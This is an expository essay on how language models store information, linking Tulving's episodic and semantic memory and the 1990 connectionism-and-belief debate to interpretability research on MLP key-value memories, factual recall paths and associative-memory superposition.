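# Memory in language models: episodic, propositional and distributed storage

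## What kinds of memory are at issue, and where can a language model keep information?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that shape every later prediction. A trained model can state that Paris is the capital of France, or outline the plot of *Hamlet*, without looking anything up, so it has evidently kept something from the training text, which can naturally be called memory. The word covers several things, and whether a language model remembers anything depends on which one is meant. Psychologists distinguish between memory for events, facts and skills. Engineers distinguish between information in the weights and information in the text the model is currently processing.

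### Memory for events, facts and skills

The psychologist Endel Tulving, who was teaching at Yale in the early 1970s, gave the distinction between memory for events and memory for facts its current form. At a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh, three papers on language understanding used a fairly new term, "semantic memory". Tulving thought the speakers meant something different from what psychologists had studied since the nineteenth century, and he wanted a name for the older subject. He called it "episodic" memory, dropping the prefix from the philosopher Stanley Munsat's term "nonepisodic". Tulving later described the distinction as "not at all original", since philosophers and amnesia researchers had long expressed similar ideas.

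In the 1972 chapter that followed, episodic memory holds information about dated events and how they relate in time and space, while semantic memory holds organised knowledge of words, concepts and their relations. Renoult and Rugg point out in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* that semantic memory, by definition, contains no record of how its content got there, which matters a good deal for language models. For example, most people who know that Paris is the capital of France don't remember when they learned it.

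Philosophers arrived at much the same division through grammar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* explains. Remembering *that* Descartes died in Sweden is propositional memory, which psychologists call semantic memory. Remembering *how* to type or play the piano is procedural memory. For episodic memory, the verb takes a direct object, as in "I remember arguing about Descartes yesterday." In 1983 Tulving used "propositional" more broadly, for both episodic and semantic memory, because the contents of both can be true or false, whereas a skill cannot. The philosophers' narrower use is more convenient for language models, since it lets one ask about facts and events separately.

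Tulving's standard for episodic memory also became more demanding, or at least more explicit. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, recalls admitting in 1983 that he had been wrong to assume that the standard laboratory experiment, in which people study a list of words and later try to recall it, dealt with episodic memory. Experimenters asked what was on the list but hardly ever asked where or when, and they ignored what remembering was like for the subject. Two subjects may give the same answer even though one recollects seeing a word and the other simply knows that it was there. Tulving used the term "autonoetic" (self-knowing) for the awareness that comes with recollection, a sense of re-living an event as part of one's own past. By 2002 he held that there is no remembering without it. Hoerl and McCormack (2024), in *The history of episodic memory*, argue that he had meant something like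 this from the beginning, but kept quiet about experience in 1972 because the psychologists he was writing for were largely hostile to the subject.

The patient known as K.C. shows that a person can know detailed, accurate facts about their own past without meeting the requirement for episodic memory. A motorcycle accident at the age of 30 left him unable to recollect a single event from his life, although he kept most of the general knowledge he had acquired before it. He could still play chess and the organ. He knew that his parents owned a summer cottage and that he had spent a lot of time there, and he could find it on a map of Ontario, but he could not remember being there.

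C.B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in 1966 that a real recollection must also derive from the experience itself, through states that the experience left behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their theory with the case of someone who got lost in a shopping mall at the age of four, forgot it completely, and later heard the story from her parents. Her belief is true and about her, but it came from her parents, so under this theory she does not recollect the event.

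An experimenter can check whether a model's output gives the what, where and when of an event, and can control the training text to see where the information came from. Testing for the sense of re-living is much harder. Tulving argued that identical answers can accompany different states of awareness, and if he is right, a model's answers alone cannot show whether it has that sense.

### Doubts about the boundary

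Some theorists deny that episodic and semantic memory are two natural kinds. Gentry and Buckner argue in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* that content does not clearly separate them, since a textbook fact such as Columbus sailing in 1492 also includes a what, a where and a when. They also argue that memories move between the two categories. Years of family holiday dinners blend into a memory of one typical dinner, which is neither a single event nor a bare fact, and recollecting any particular dinner draws on general knowledge of what such dinners are like. They do not accept patients such as K.C. as decisive evidence for the distinction, because people with supposedly pure episodic loss also show subtle problems with factual memory.

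K.C. also could not imagine his future, which raises a different doubt about episodic memory. Many researchers now think one brain system serves both remembering and imagining. In *Eliminating episodic memory?*, Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll point out that on some versions of this view, nothing in the brain is specific to episodic memory, so it would not be a real kind. They resist that conclusion, citing recent evidence of mechanisms and representations that seem specific to memory.

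Recent brain imaging gives the sceptics some support. Earlier scans had shown considerable overlap between episodic and semantic retrieval, but badly matched tasks or poor signal might have caused it. Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the two in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*. According to Technology Networks' *The Same Brain Areas Are Involved in Different Types of Memory*, 40 people recalled pairings of logos and brand names, some known from ordinary life and others learned earlier in the experiment. The scans showed no difference in activity between successful recall of the two sorts. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because scans of blood flow are coarse, so two processes could share a region, and studying a logo in a laboratory gives people less to remember than most events do.

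The vocabulary can still be useful for language models despite these doubts. We can ask whether a system has information about particular occasions, even if human memory doesn't sharply separate such information from other kinds. But using a human term for a model's memory doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory designs for language models, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the human terms to describe designs and warn against reading them as evidence that human and model memory are equivalent.

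### From prompt to answer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, often dozens, each with two main parts.

The attention part moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it scores the relevance of that token and every earlier one, averages information from them weighted by the scores, and adds the result to the token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. In a simple version, it takes the vector *x* at a position and adds W₂ *f*(W₁*x*) to it, where W₁ and W₂ are large tables of weights and *f* is a function that suppresses most negative numbers. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every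 token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

W₁ and W₂ are the same for every prompt. The vector *x* and everything the model computes from it are activations, which are temporary numbers that depend on the current text.

The prompt "The capital of France is" is about five tokens long. At first, each token's vector holds little more than the token's identity and its position. As the vectors pass through the blocks, attention carries information from "capital" and "France" to later positions, and the MLP layers add further information to each vector. After the last block, the vector at "is" gives "Paris" the highest probability. The prompt doesn't mention Paris, so the connection must have come from the weights.

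### Where information can stay

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three places where a language model can hold information: the weights, the context window and an external store.

Information in the weights, called parametric memory, comes from training, and the weights ordinarily stay frozen afterwards. When a conversation ends, the model therefore retains nothing from it in the weights unless the developers later train on a saved transcript. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several exceptions, research designs such as Titans that update some of their parameters while in use. Liang and colleagues add that the weights encode knowledge as probabilities rather than as precise records, and they connect this with models' tendency to state falsehoods when they lack firm evidence.

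The context window is the text that the model can read while producing its next token, including the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any pasted documents. In some recent models it holds millions of tokens. If a user mentions that her dog is called Bruno, the model can use the name ten messages later without any change to its weights. The program caches the activations that attention needs from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Models tend to neglect material in the middle of a long text. A new conversation begins with an empty window, apart from any standing instructions from the developer, so the model can no longer read the dog's name there. This is why Liang and colleagues call language models "natively stateless".

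An external store is a database or a collection of files outside the model. It remains after the conversation ends, for as long as someone keeps it, and people can inspect, correct or delete its entries. In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the store for relevant passages and copies them into the context window. A chatbot that asks about Bruno a month later is probably working from a saved note that it rereads each time.

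Papers disagree about how to classify a model's memory. Han and colleagues count attention caches as "parametric" along with the weights, although by their own account that category then runs from transient session caches to durable edits. Using the word only for the weights keeps temporary and lasting storage separate. Zhoubian and colleagues grant that ordinary trained weights encode knowledge but leave them out of their classification, because they are interested in memory that changes over time or actively stores and retrieves context. That is reasonable for an engineer choosing a design, but most of the hard questions about what kind of memory a model has concern the weights, because the weights have no list of entries to consult. An external store can keep a log of additions and removals. Han and colleagues judge their parametric category weakest on both auditing and deletion.

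### Looking inside

Researchers have to measure or alter a model's internal workings to find out how it arrived at "Paris", and they commonly use three techniques to do so.

Ablation means switching off part of a model, for example by replacing the output of one MLP layer with zeros, and running the prompt again. If the model no longer outputs "Paris", it needed that part for the answer, though the fact may be stored elsewhere.

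Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, such as one containing "France" and one containing "Italy", and copies activations from a chosen point in the first run into the same point in the second. If the second run then produces "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activations carried enough information to change the answer.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with the property, but the model may not use that information.

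These tools, and the older vocabulary of events and facts, let us ask three questions about a trained model. Does it retain the occasion on which it learned something, such as the particular document or moment, or only what it learned? Does it store facts separately enough that someone could edit the stored capital of France without changing that of Italy, even though the same weights serve both? Is the stored information sorted into true and false, given that the training text contained plenty of both?

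## Can a network that spreads facts over all its weights hold separate propositions?

Philosophers were arguing about whether a network can hold separate facts long before language models existed. During the 1980s, a growing number of cognitive scientists modelled thinking with networks of simple units, in which training sets the strengths of the connections. This approach is called connectionism, and transformers descend from it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if networks of a certain kind are the right account of human memory, then people have no beliefs, just as there are no witches. Stich had sketched the idea earlier in *From connectionism to eliminativism*.

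Their conclusion was about people, but their reasoning applies to any network that spreads facts over all its weights. They held that nothing in such a network is the record of one particular proposition. If they were right, and if language models are such networks, it makes no sense to look for a model's memory that Paris is the capital of France as something separate from its memory that Rome is the capital of Italy.

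### What common sense assumes about beliefs

The argument starts from folk psychology, the way people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory and use the term "propositional modularity" for three of its assumptions about beliefs. The first is that beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain, lose or use them one at a time. The second is that they are semantically interpretable, so each has a content, such as that the keys are in the refrigerator. The third is that they cause behaviour and other beliefs.

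Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. This may be unusual, but it is easy to understand. To have the belief at all, Henry must know about cars, keys and refrigerators, and learning where the keys are may lead him to other conclusions, such as that they aren't in his jacket. Treating beliefs as separate propositions assumes only that, once the background is in place, one belief can come or go while the rest stay the same.

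The Inspector Clouseau example is about which beliefs someone uses to reach a conclusion. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He held both beliefs all along, but he may have used only one of them. Common sense assumes that there is usually a fact about whether he used the first, the second or both.

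People also assume that those who share a belief have something in common that helps to explain what they do. Psychologists who study memory rely on this assumption when they predict that subjects who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie will probably remember it. One can generalise about the subjects who remember this, even though their minds may differ in many other ways.

Most psychological models of memory before connectionism fitted these assumptions easily. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node and leave everything else unchanged. A search through the network may or may not activate the node for the proposition that cats have paws, and the modeller can check which happened.

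### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues illustrated this with a small network, Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to answer "true" or "false" to 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish. They encoded each proposition as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, using the first eight digits for the animal and the last eight for the property.

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer | Training |
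|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true | A and B |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true | A and B |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false | A and B |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | true | neither |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | true | B only |

Each input unit connects to each hidden unit. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so an input of 0 has no influence. A hidden unit adds up the influences it receives, adds its own constant, called a bias, and turns the total into an activation. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". Training adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition in the set and below 0.1 for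 every false one.

The trained network consists of 73 numbers: 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, four hidden biases, four weights from the hidden units to the output, and one output bias. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, so the network computes its answer from 32 of the 64 input weights and the other nine numbers, 41 in total. It also uses 33 of these to answer "Cats have fur". No weight or unit is dedicated to the proposition that dogs have fur.

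Network A also gave correct answers to propositions that were not in its training set, such as "true" for "Cats have legs" and "false" for "Cats have scales". This is evidence against the complaint that such networks only memorise, but it also makes it harder to say what the network has stored. In the codes, the third and fourth digits are 1 only for fish. The properties that go with dogs and cats all have at least four 1s in their codes, and the properties that go with fish have fewer. A single rule that compares these two features therefore gives the right answer to all 16 training propositions and to the new ones. If the network learned something like this rule, it never stored 16 separate items, and removing "Dogs have fur" alone would mean adding an exception to the rule.

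Ramsey, Stich and Garon attribute the difficulty to how the network stores information. Each answer depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other answers. In a semantic network, one can ask whether the stored proposition that cats have fur played a role in an answer about dogs. They say this question has no clear meaning for Network A, because no part of the network represents that proposition and could have been active or inactive.

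They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be one extra node. Networks A and B instead differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond to the one extra fact. One could train more networks on a few more or a few fewer propositions. All of them would give "true" for "Dogs have fur", but no shared feature of their weights and units would explain why. They call such networks "a chaotically disjunctive set", whereas common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind.

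The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained separately on identical data can end up with quite different weights, so the differences between A and B may not all be due to the proposition about fish eggs. Also, failing to see a pattern in two lists of 73 numbers doesn't show that none exists.

### Where a separate record might be hiding

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like Network A, there is strong reason to doubt that people have beliefs as common sense understands them. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory does work this way. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept their argument and conclude that human memory must work in some other way.

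They also restrict the thesis to networks that meet three conditions. The information must be widely distributed over the weights. The individual hidden units must have no natural interpretation as symbols, a feature they call "subsymbolic". The term comes from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), where the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Finally, the network must be meant as a psychological theory in its own right. If it only describes the machinery on which a more conventional system runs, that system may still contain separate beliefs.

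Some critics replied that Network A was a toy, and that nobody would ever train a network to recognise a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand. Even if they were right, this would not refute the thesis, which only claims what follows if such networks are good models of memory. The objection is also weaker now, because language models are trained networks that answer questions about far more facts than that.

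A better objection is that the separate records may be there but hard to see. A word processor may store parts of one sentence at scattered addresses in a computer's memory, and someone who inspected those addresses would have trouble finding the sentence. But a person who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others alone, so the sentence is functionally discrete even though it isn't stored in one place. A network might have a similar hidden code.

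Ramsey, Stich and Garon admit that they have no argument against the possibility of a hidden code that stores propositions separately, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their case. They ask only that critics give some reason to expect one. That was fair in 1990, when there were few ways to look for such a code in a trained network, but it left their argument open to refutation by experiment.

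Other critics suggested that each belief might be a separate pattern of activation in the hidden units. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently in hundredths), and each proposition produces its own set of four values. The reply is that beliefs last much longer than activation patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, often without thinking about it for months, and have held countless other beliefs at the same time. A network has only one pattern of activation at a time, and only while it is processing something. The reply seems right for language models too, since their activations are just as temporary.

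A natural next proposal is that the belief is the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern, which it has even when inactive, just as a sugar cube is soluble while dry. The authors agree that dispositions last long enough. But they think that in Network A the disposition to respond one way to one proposition is "functionally inseparable" from the dispositions to respond to others, so it can't be active in one episode and idle in another as Clouseau's beliefs can. This reply is much less convincing. The dispute is about whether the dispositions can be separated, and the authors infer that they can't from the fact that they share weights.

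### Does sharing weights rule out separate facts?

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), the philosopher Frances Egan finds a gap near the start of this argument. Ramsey and colleagues begin with the premise that the network has no discrete part for each proposition, and conclude that the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role. This follows only if a representation has to be a discrete part to have effects. A representation spread over many weights might have effects too, and they give no argument that it doesn't.

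Egan adds that scientists don't generally expect an item that is distinct at one level of description to be distinct at the level below. A geneticist can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if biochemistry has no special category for the molecules that make up the gene. Biochemists had long since traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin, so the example is a poor one, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

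Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, claim to have built a network that stores its facts in shared weights and can still lose them one at a time. They offer it as a counterexample to the idea that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. Egan describes the network as very simple and says that a single representation, stored in a distributed way, can be added or deleted.

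It is easy to see with a little arithmetic how this could be possible. Take a network with four inputs, four weights and no hidden units, and give it three facts about dogs, with these codes:

- fur: (1, 1, 1, 1)
- paws: (1, 1, −1, −1)
- fleas: (1, −1, 1, −1)

The network multiplies each number in a code by the corresponding weight and adds the results. An output of 1 means the fact is stored, and 0 means it isn't. To store a fact, we add a quarter of its code to the weights. After storing all three, the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, and each of the three codes gives an output of 1. To delete the fact about paws, we subtract a quarter of its code, which leaves weights of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. All four weights have changed, but the outputs for fur and fleas are still 1, and the output for paws is now 0.

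We can even tell which stored facts were active. When the full network processes the code for fur, the quarter-code for paws contributes 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The stored fact about paws therefore makes no difference to the answer about fur, even though it has a share in every weight.

Defenders of the 1990 argument can answer that any facts that are discrete in such a network aren't really distributed. The original text gives them some support, because Ramsey and colleagues define a widely distributed network as one in which one can't isolate the representation of a particular proposition in the units, weights and biases. The four-weight network doesn't meet this definition, since we have just isolated the fact about paws. But if "distributed" means that nobody can separate the facts, it hardly needs an argument that a distributed network has no separate facts. One would still have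 to show that a given network is distributed in this strong sense, and finding that its facts share weights isn't enough to show that.

The counterexamples show that facts can share weights and still be separable, but they don't show that training produces separable facts. The codes in the four-weight network were chosen not to interfere with each other, and four weights leave room for only four such codes. The codes in Network A overlap, and its hidden units make the sums harder to untangle. A large trained model could resemble either network, or resemble one for some facts and the other for the rest.

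### Which belief did the work?

Andy Clark, another philosopher, accepts that we must be able to say which belief caused an action, but denies that this requires finding a separate part of the network for that belief. Stich's reply to him, *Do True Believers Exist?*, describes Clark's alternative, which is to ask what would have happened without the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there was a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, the belief about the crash was a cause and the belief about cats was not, even if her brain stores the two thoroughly mixed together.

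Stich replies with the Clouseau example. Suppose the train belief is the one that led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion from that. On Clark's test, the train belief would then not count as a cause, even though it was one. Such cases are common because people often have several independent grounds for the same conclusion.

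This is a good objection to the simple version of the test. The test still works when there is no backup, as in the car crash, and it gives experimenters an experiment to run, which inspecting the weights alone does not. When there is a backup, they have to look at the episode as it happened. If they could remove the information about the train halfway through Clouseau's reasoning, and keep the information about the hotel from replacing it, they would find out whether his reasoning depended on the train. Activation patching allows roughly this sort of intervention on a model, though nobody can do it to a person.

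Clark later denied that common sense is committed to beliefs being straightforward causes, a change of position that Stich (1994) reviews in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*. He followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that if we can reliably predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational believer, it really is a believer, whatever is inside it. A robot that runs on an enormous look-up table might pass this standard, so Clark added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept. Stich objects that his cat surely can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet his family would insist that it has beliefs. Clark's reply blocks the 1990 argument only by giving up the assumption that made the argument interesting, and it doesn't make it easier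 to find out what a network has stored.

Egan thinks common sense requires beliefs to be inner states that have content and cause behaviour, but requires nothing about how the brain or any other machinery realises them. As evidence, she points out that children can explain people by their beliefs and desires at about six, with no sign of having views on cognitive architecture. On her view, common sense would be false of us if, for example, Martians were moving our limbs by remote control, but not merely because our memories share connections. I find no reason in the 1990 paper to think that common sense requires more, and her answer seems to succeed against the claim that distributed memory would leave us without beliefs. Egan does grant that beliefs must behave separately, and her answer doesn't settle whether the facts stored in a given network do.

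Stich himself came to doubt the last step of the argument, which goes from common sense being badly wrong about beliefs to there being no beliefs. Chemists who rejected the phlogiston theory concluded that phlogiston did not exist, but astronomers after Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets and still accepted that there were planets. In 1990 Stich and his co-authors had called the choice between these outcomes a judgement call. In his reply to Clark, he suspects that the claim that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false, because nothing settles whether "belief" still refers to anything once the common-sense theory of belief has failed. Researchers can still investigate whether a network's facts are separable, because that doesn't depend on the word "belief".

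### What do two networks that have the same fact share?

The complaint about Networks A and B was that they have nothing relevant in common apart from their answers. Smolensky had already described a looser kind of similarity. In his example, the patterns of activation that represent coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar share no identical part that means "coffee", but they have a family resemblance. If that is enough, the demand for one identical feature was too strict. But this answers only half of the complaint, because the coffee patterns all occur inside one network, while A and B are different networks.

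In one sense, networks that give the same answer always share something. Each possible version of Network A is a point in a space with 73 dimensions, one for each weight or bias, and the versions whose output for "Dogs have fur" is above 0.9 make up a region of that space. Belonging to this region does not explain why the networks give the same answer, because the region is defined by that answer. A useful shared feature would be one that researchers could recognise without asking the question and could use to predict something further, such as how the network will answer a related question.

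### Three tests for a trained model

The dispute yields three tests that researchers can apply to a trained model.

*Can a fact be removed alone?* Henry's case raises this question, and Egan adds that forgetting a fact also removes beliefs that follow from it. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by telephone. A fair test therefore lets a fact's consequences go with it but requires unrelated facts to stay. A model that loses the capital of France should no longer be able to say what letter that capital begins with, but it should still be able to name the capital of Italy. The test is harder for facts like "Cats have legs", because a model may work out the deleted fact again from a general pattern.

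Clouseau's case is about whether one fact can be active while others are idle. Removing facts and checking the answers is not enough to tell when the model has a backup route to the same answer, so researchers have to follow or alter the activations as the model responds.

*Do different models that know the fact share a describable feature?* The feature must be something besides giving the correct answer. It can be a similarity between patterns, and the models' weights don't have to be identical.

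A model might pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, researchers could delete the same fact cleanly from two models but find no resemblance between the changes required. The results may also be a matter of degree. Deleting one fact might slightly damage a few others, and we have no common-sense rule for how much damage is too much.

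## How does a transformer store and retrieve a fact, and how many facts fit?

Removing a single fact from a language model requires knowing how the weights store it and how the model gets from a question to an answer. Research on this began with the MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The formula for an MLP layer, W₂ *f*(W₁*x*), can be read as a lookup. Call each row of W₁ a key, kᵢ, and the matching column of W₂ a value, vᵢ. The layer takes the dot product of *x* with every key, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Once *f* has suppressed the negative results, each remaining number sets how much of the corresponding value the layer adds:

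MLP(*x*) = *f*(k₁·*x*) v₁ + *f*(k₂·*x*) v₂ + …

A dictionary returns one entry, but this layer returns a blend of all the values whose keys match to some degree.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied what the keys and values contain after training. They write the formula as FF(*x*) = *f*(*x*·Kᵀ)·V, where the rows of K are the keys and the rows of V are the values. Their model, trained on text from Wikipedia, had 16 layers with 4,096 key-value pairs each. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, found the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in the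 lower layers mostly responded to wording, while those in the upper layers more often responded to topics.

The values were harder to interpret. One can turn a value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens, just as the model does with its final vector. If each pair were a simple record, the value's top token should be the one that came next in the passage that most activated the key. The two tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers, and they matched for at most 3.5% of pairs in the upper layers. That rate is thousands of times higher than chance, but far lower than one would expect from a table of questions and answers.

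A typical input also activated many pairs at once, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value, so the prediction came from the combination of values. When a value's top token did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of".

Any MLP layer has the key-value form, even one with random weights, so the formula doesn't show that the layer holds facts. The experiment does show that many keys respond to recognisable patterns. But a pattern such as "ends with the word *press*" is neither true nor false, so responding to such patterns is not enough to make a layer a store of propositions.

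MLP layers have changed somewhat since 2020, and many models now use gated layers, which compare *x* with two lists of keys and multiply the results, so that each value has two keys. The key-value reading is still useful. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into many simpler features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the MLP layers' own key-value pairs are almost as easy to interpret as those features.

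### The path from subject to answer

Recalling a fact takes more than a lookup in one layer. To continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to use attention to combine information from "Beats Music" and "owned by" at the last token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how this happens in GPT-2 and GPT-J, both now several generations old. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts, all of which that model completed correctly.

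They first stopped the last token from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking its attention to the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in later layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

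Meanwhile, the vector at the subject's last token has been collecting information. When the researchers turned the vector for "Iron Man" into a ranking of tokens, "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" were near the top. To measure this enrichment, they calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. Zeroing the output of early MLP layers reduced it by about 88% in GPT-2, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%, so most of the enrichment comes from the MLP layers.

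The model still has to pick out the one attribute that the question asks for. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer sent the last token an update whose top token was the eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Attention did more than copy, because on average the answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector before attention moved it to first place. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. In about 30% of the cases where attention supplied the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of one of these heads already linked the subject to the answer.

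If this account is right, the model's knowledge of who owns Beats Music involves many early MLP layers and some attention heads in later layers. However, the evidence that the enriched vector contains *facts* is rather loose, because a token counts as an attribute if it appears in text about the subject, whatever the connection. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The researchers also acknowledge that the method for turning vectors into tokens is approximate, especially in early layers.

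Later work has shown that the roles of attention and MLP layers in recalling facts vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, recall depended more on attention than on MLP layers. The claim that transformers store their facts in MLP layers is therefore too general.

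### Adding facts together in one matrix

The 1990 argument was about facts that share weights. The four-weight network in the previous section stored such facts without interference only because their codes were chosen to prevent it. A standard model called a linear associative memory shows what happens when codes do interfere. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani et al., 2024) applies this model to both the attention and MLP weights of a transformer.

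To store one fact, we multiply every entry of its value vector v by every entry of its key vector k. This gives a table of numbers, written v kᵀ. To store several facts, we add their tables together:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

To look a fact up, we multiply W by its key:

W kᵢ = (kᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ

The first term is the value we want. The second is interference, or cross-talk, which is the sum of all the other stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and ours. If the keys are all at right angles, their dot products are zero and the interference vanishes.

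Suppose the key for France and the value for Paris are both (1, 0), and the key for Italy and the value for Rome are both (0.6, 0.8). The France table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the Italy table has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Adding them gives a matrix W with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying W by the key for France gives (1.36, 0.48). To find the answer, we take the dot product of this output with each value and choose the highest score. Paris scores 1.36 and Rome scores 0.6 × 1.36 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 1.20, so the answer is Paris. With the key for Italy, Rome scores 1.36 and Paris scores 1.20, so the answer is Rome. Both facts can be recalled even though the fact about Italy is stored across all four weights, including the one that stores the fact about France.

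If we now subtract the Italy table from W, we get exactly the matrix we would have had if we had never stored that fact. Common sense says Henry can forget a single fact this cleanly, and the same is possible here even though the stored facts overlap. Paris's lead over Rome even grows from 0.16 to 0.40, because the Italy fact no longer interferes. But the matrix still produces an output for Italy, and the highest-scoring answer is now Paris rather than "I don't know".

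Interference limits how many facts fit. Let's add another fact to the original matrix, with Spain as the key (0.8, 0.6) and Madrid as the value (0, 1).

| Facts in the matrix | Question | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Italy | France | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.48 | correct |
| France, Italy | Italy | 1.20 | 1.36 | 0.80 | correct |
| France only | France | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | correct |
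| France only | Italy | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | forgotten |
| All three | France | 1.36 | 1.84 | 1.28 | wrong |
| All three | Italy | 1.20 | 2.13 | 1.76 | correct |
| All three | Spain | 1.38 | 2.24 | 1.77 | wrong |

When four weights store three facts, every question gets the answer "Rome", but subtracting the Spain table recovers the fact about France.

Large matrices are much less crowded than this one, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. In 1,024 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about ±0.03. If we store 10,000 random pairs in a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, the right value scores about 1 and a wrong one typically scores about ±0.1. The matrix holds about ten times as many facts as it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, which means adding many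 items together along slightly overlapping directions, so that there can be more items than dimensions.

An associative memory can also store how likely each token is to follow another. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix, due to Bietti and colleagues, that does this by adding up a term for each pair of tokens, multiplied by the logarithm of that probability. Because the tokens' vectors are nearly at right angles, looking up one token returns the likely next ones.

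### Why a trained model is harder to take apart

We could remove the fact about Italy because we knew its key and value. Someone who had only the four weights couldn't work out that key and value, because infinitely many other sets of pairs produce the same matrix. One such set stores (1.36, 0.48) under the key (1, 0) and (0.48, 0.64) under the key (0, 1).

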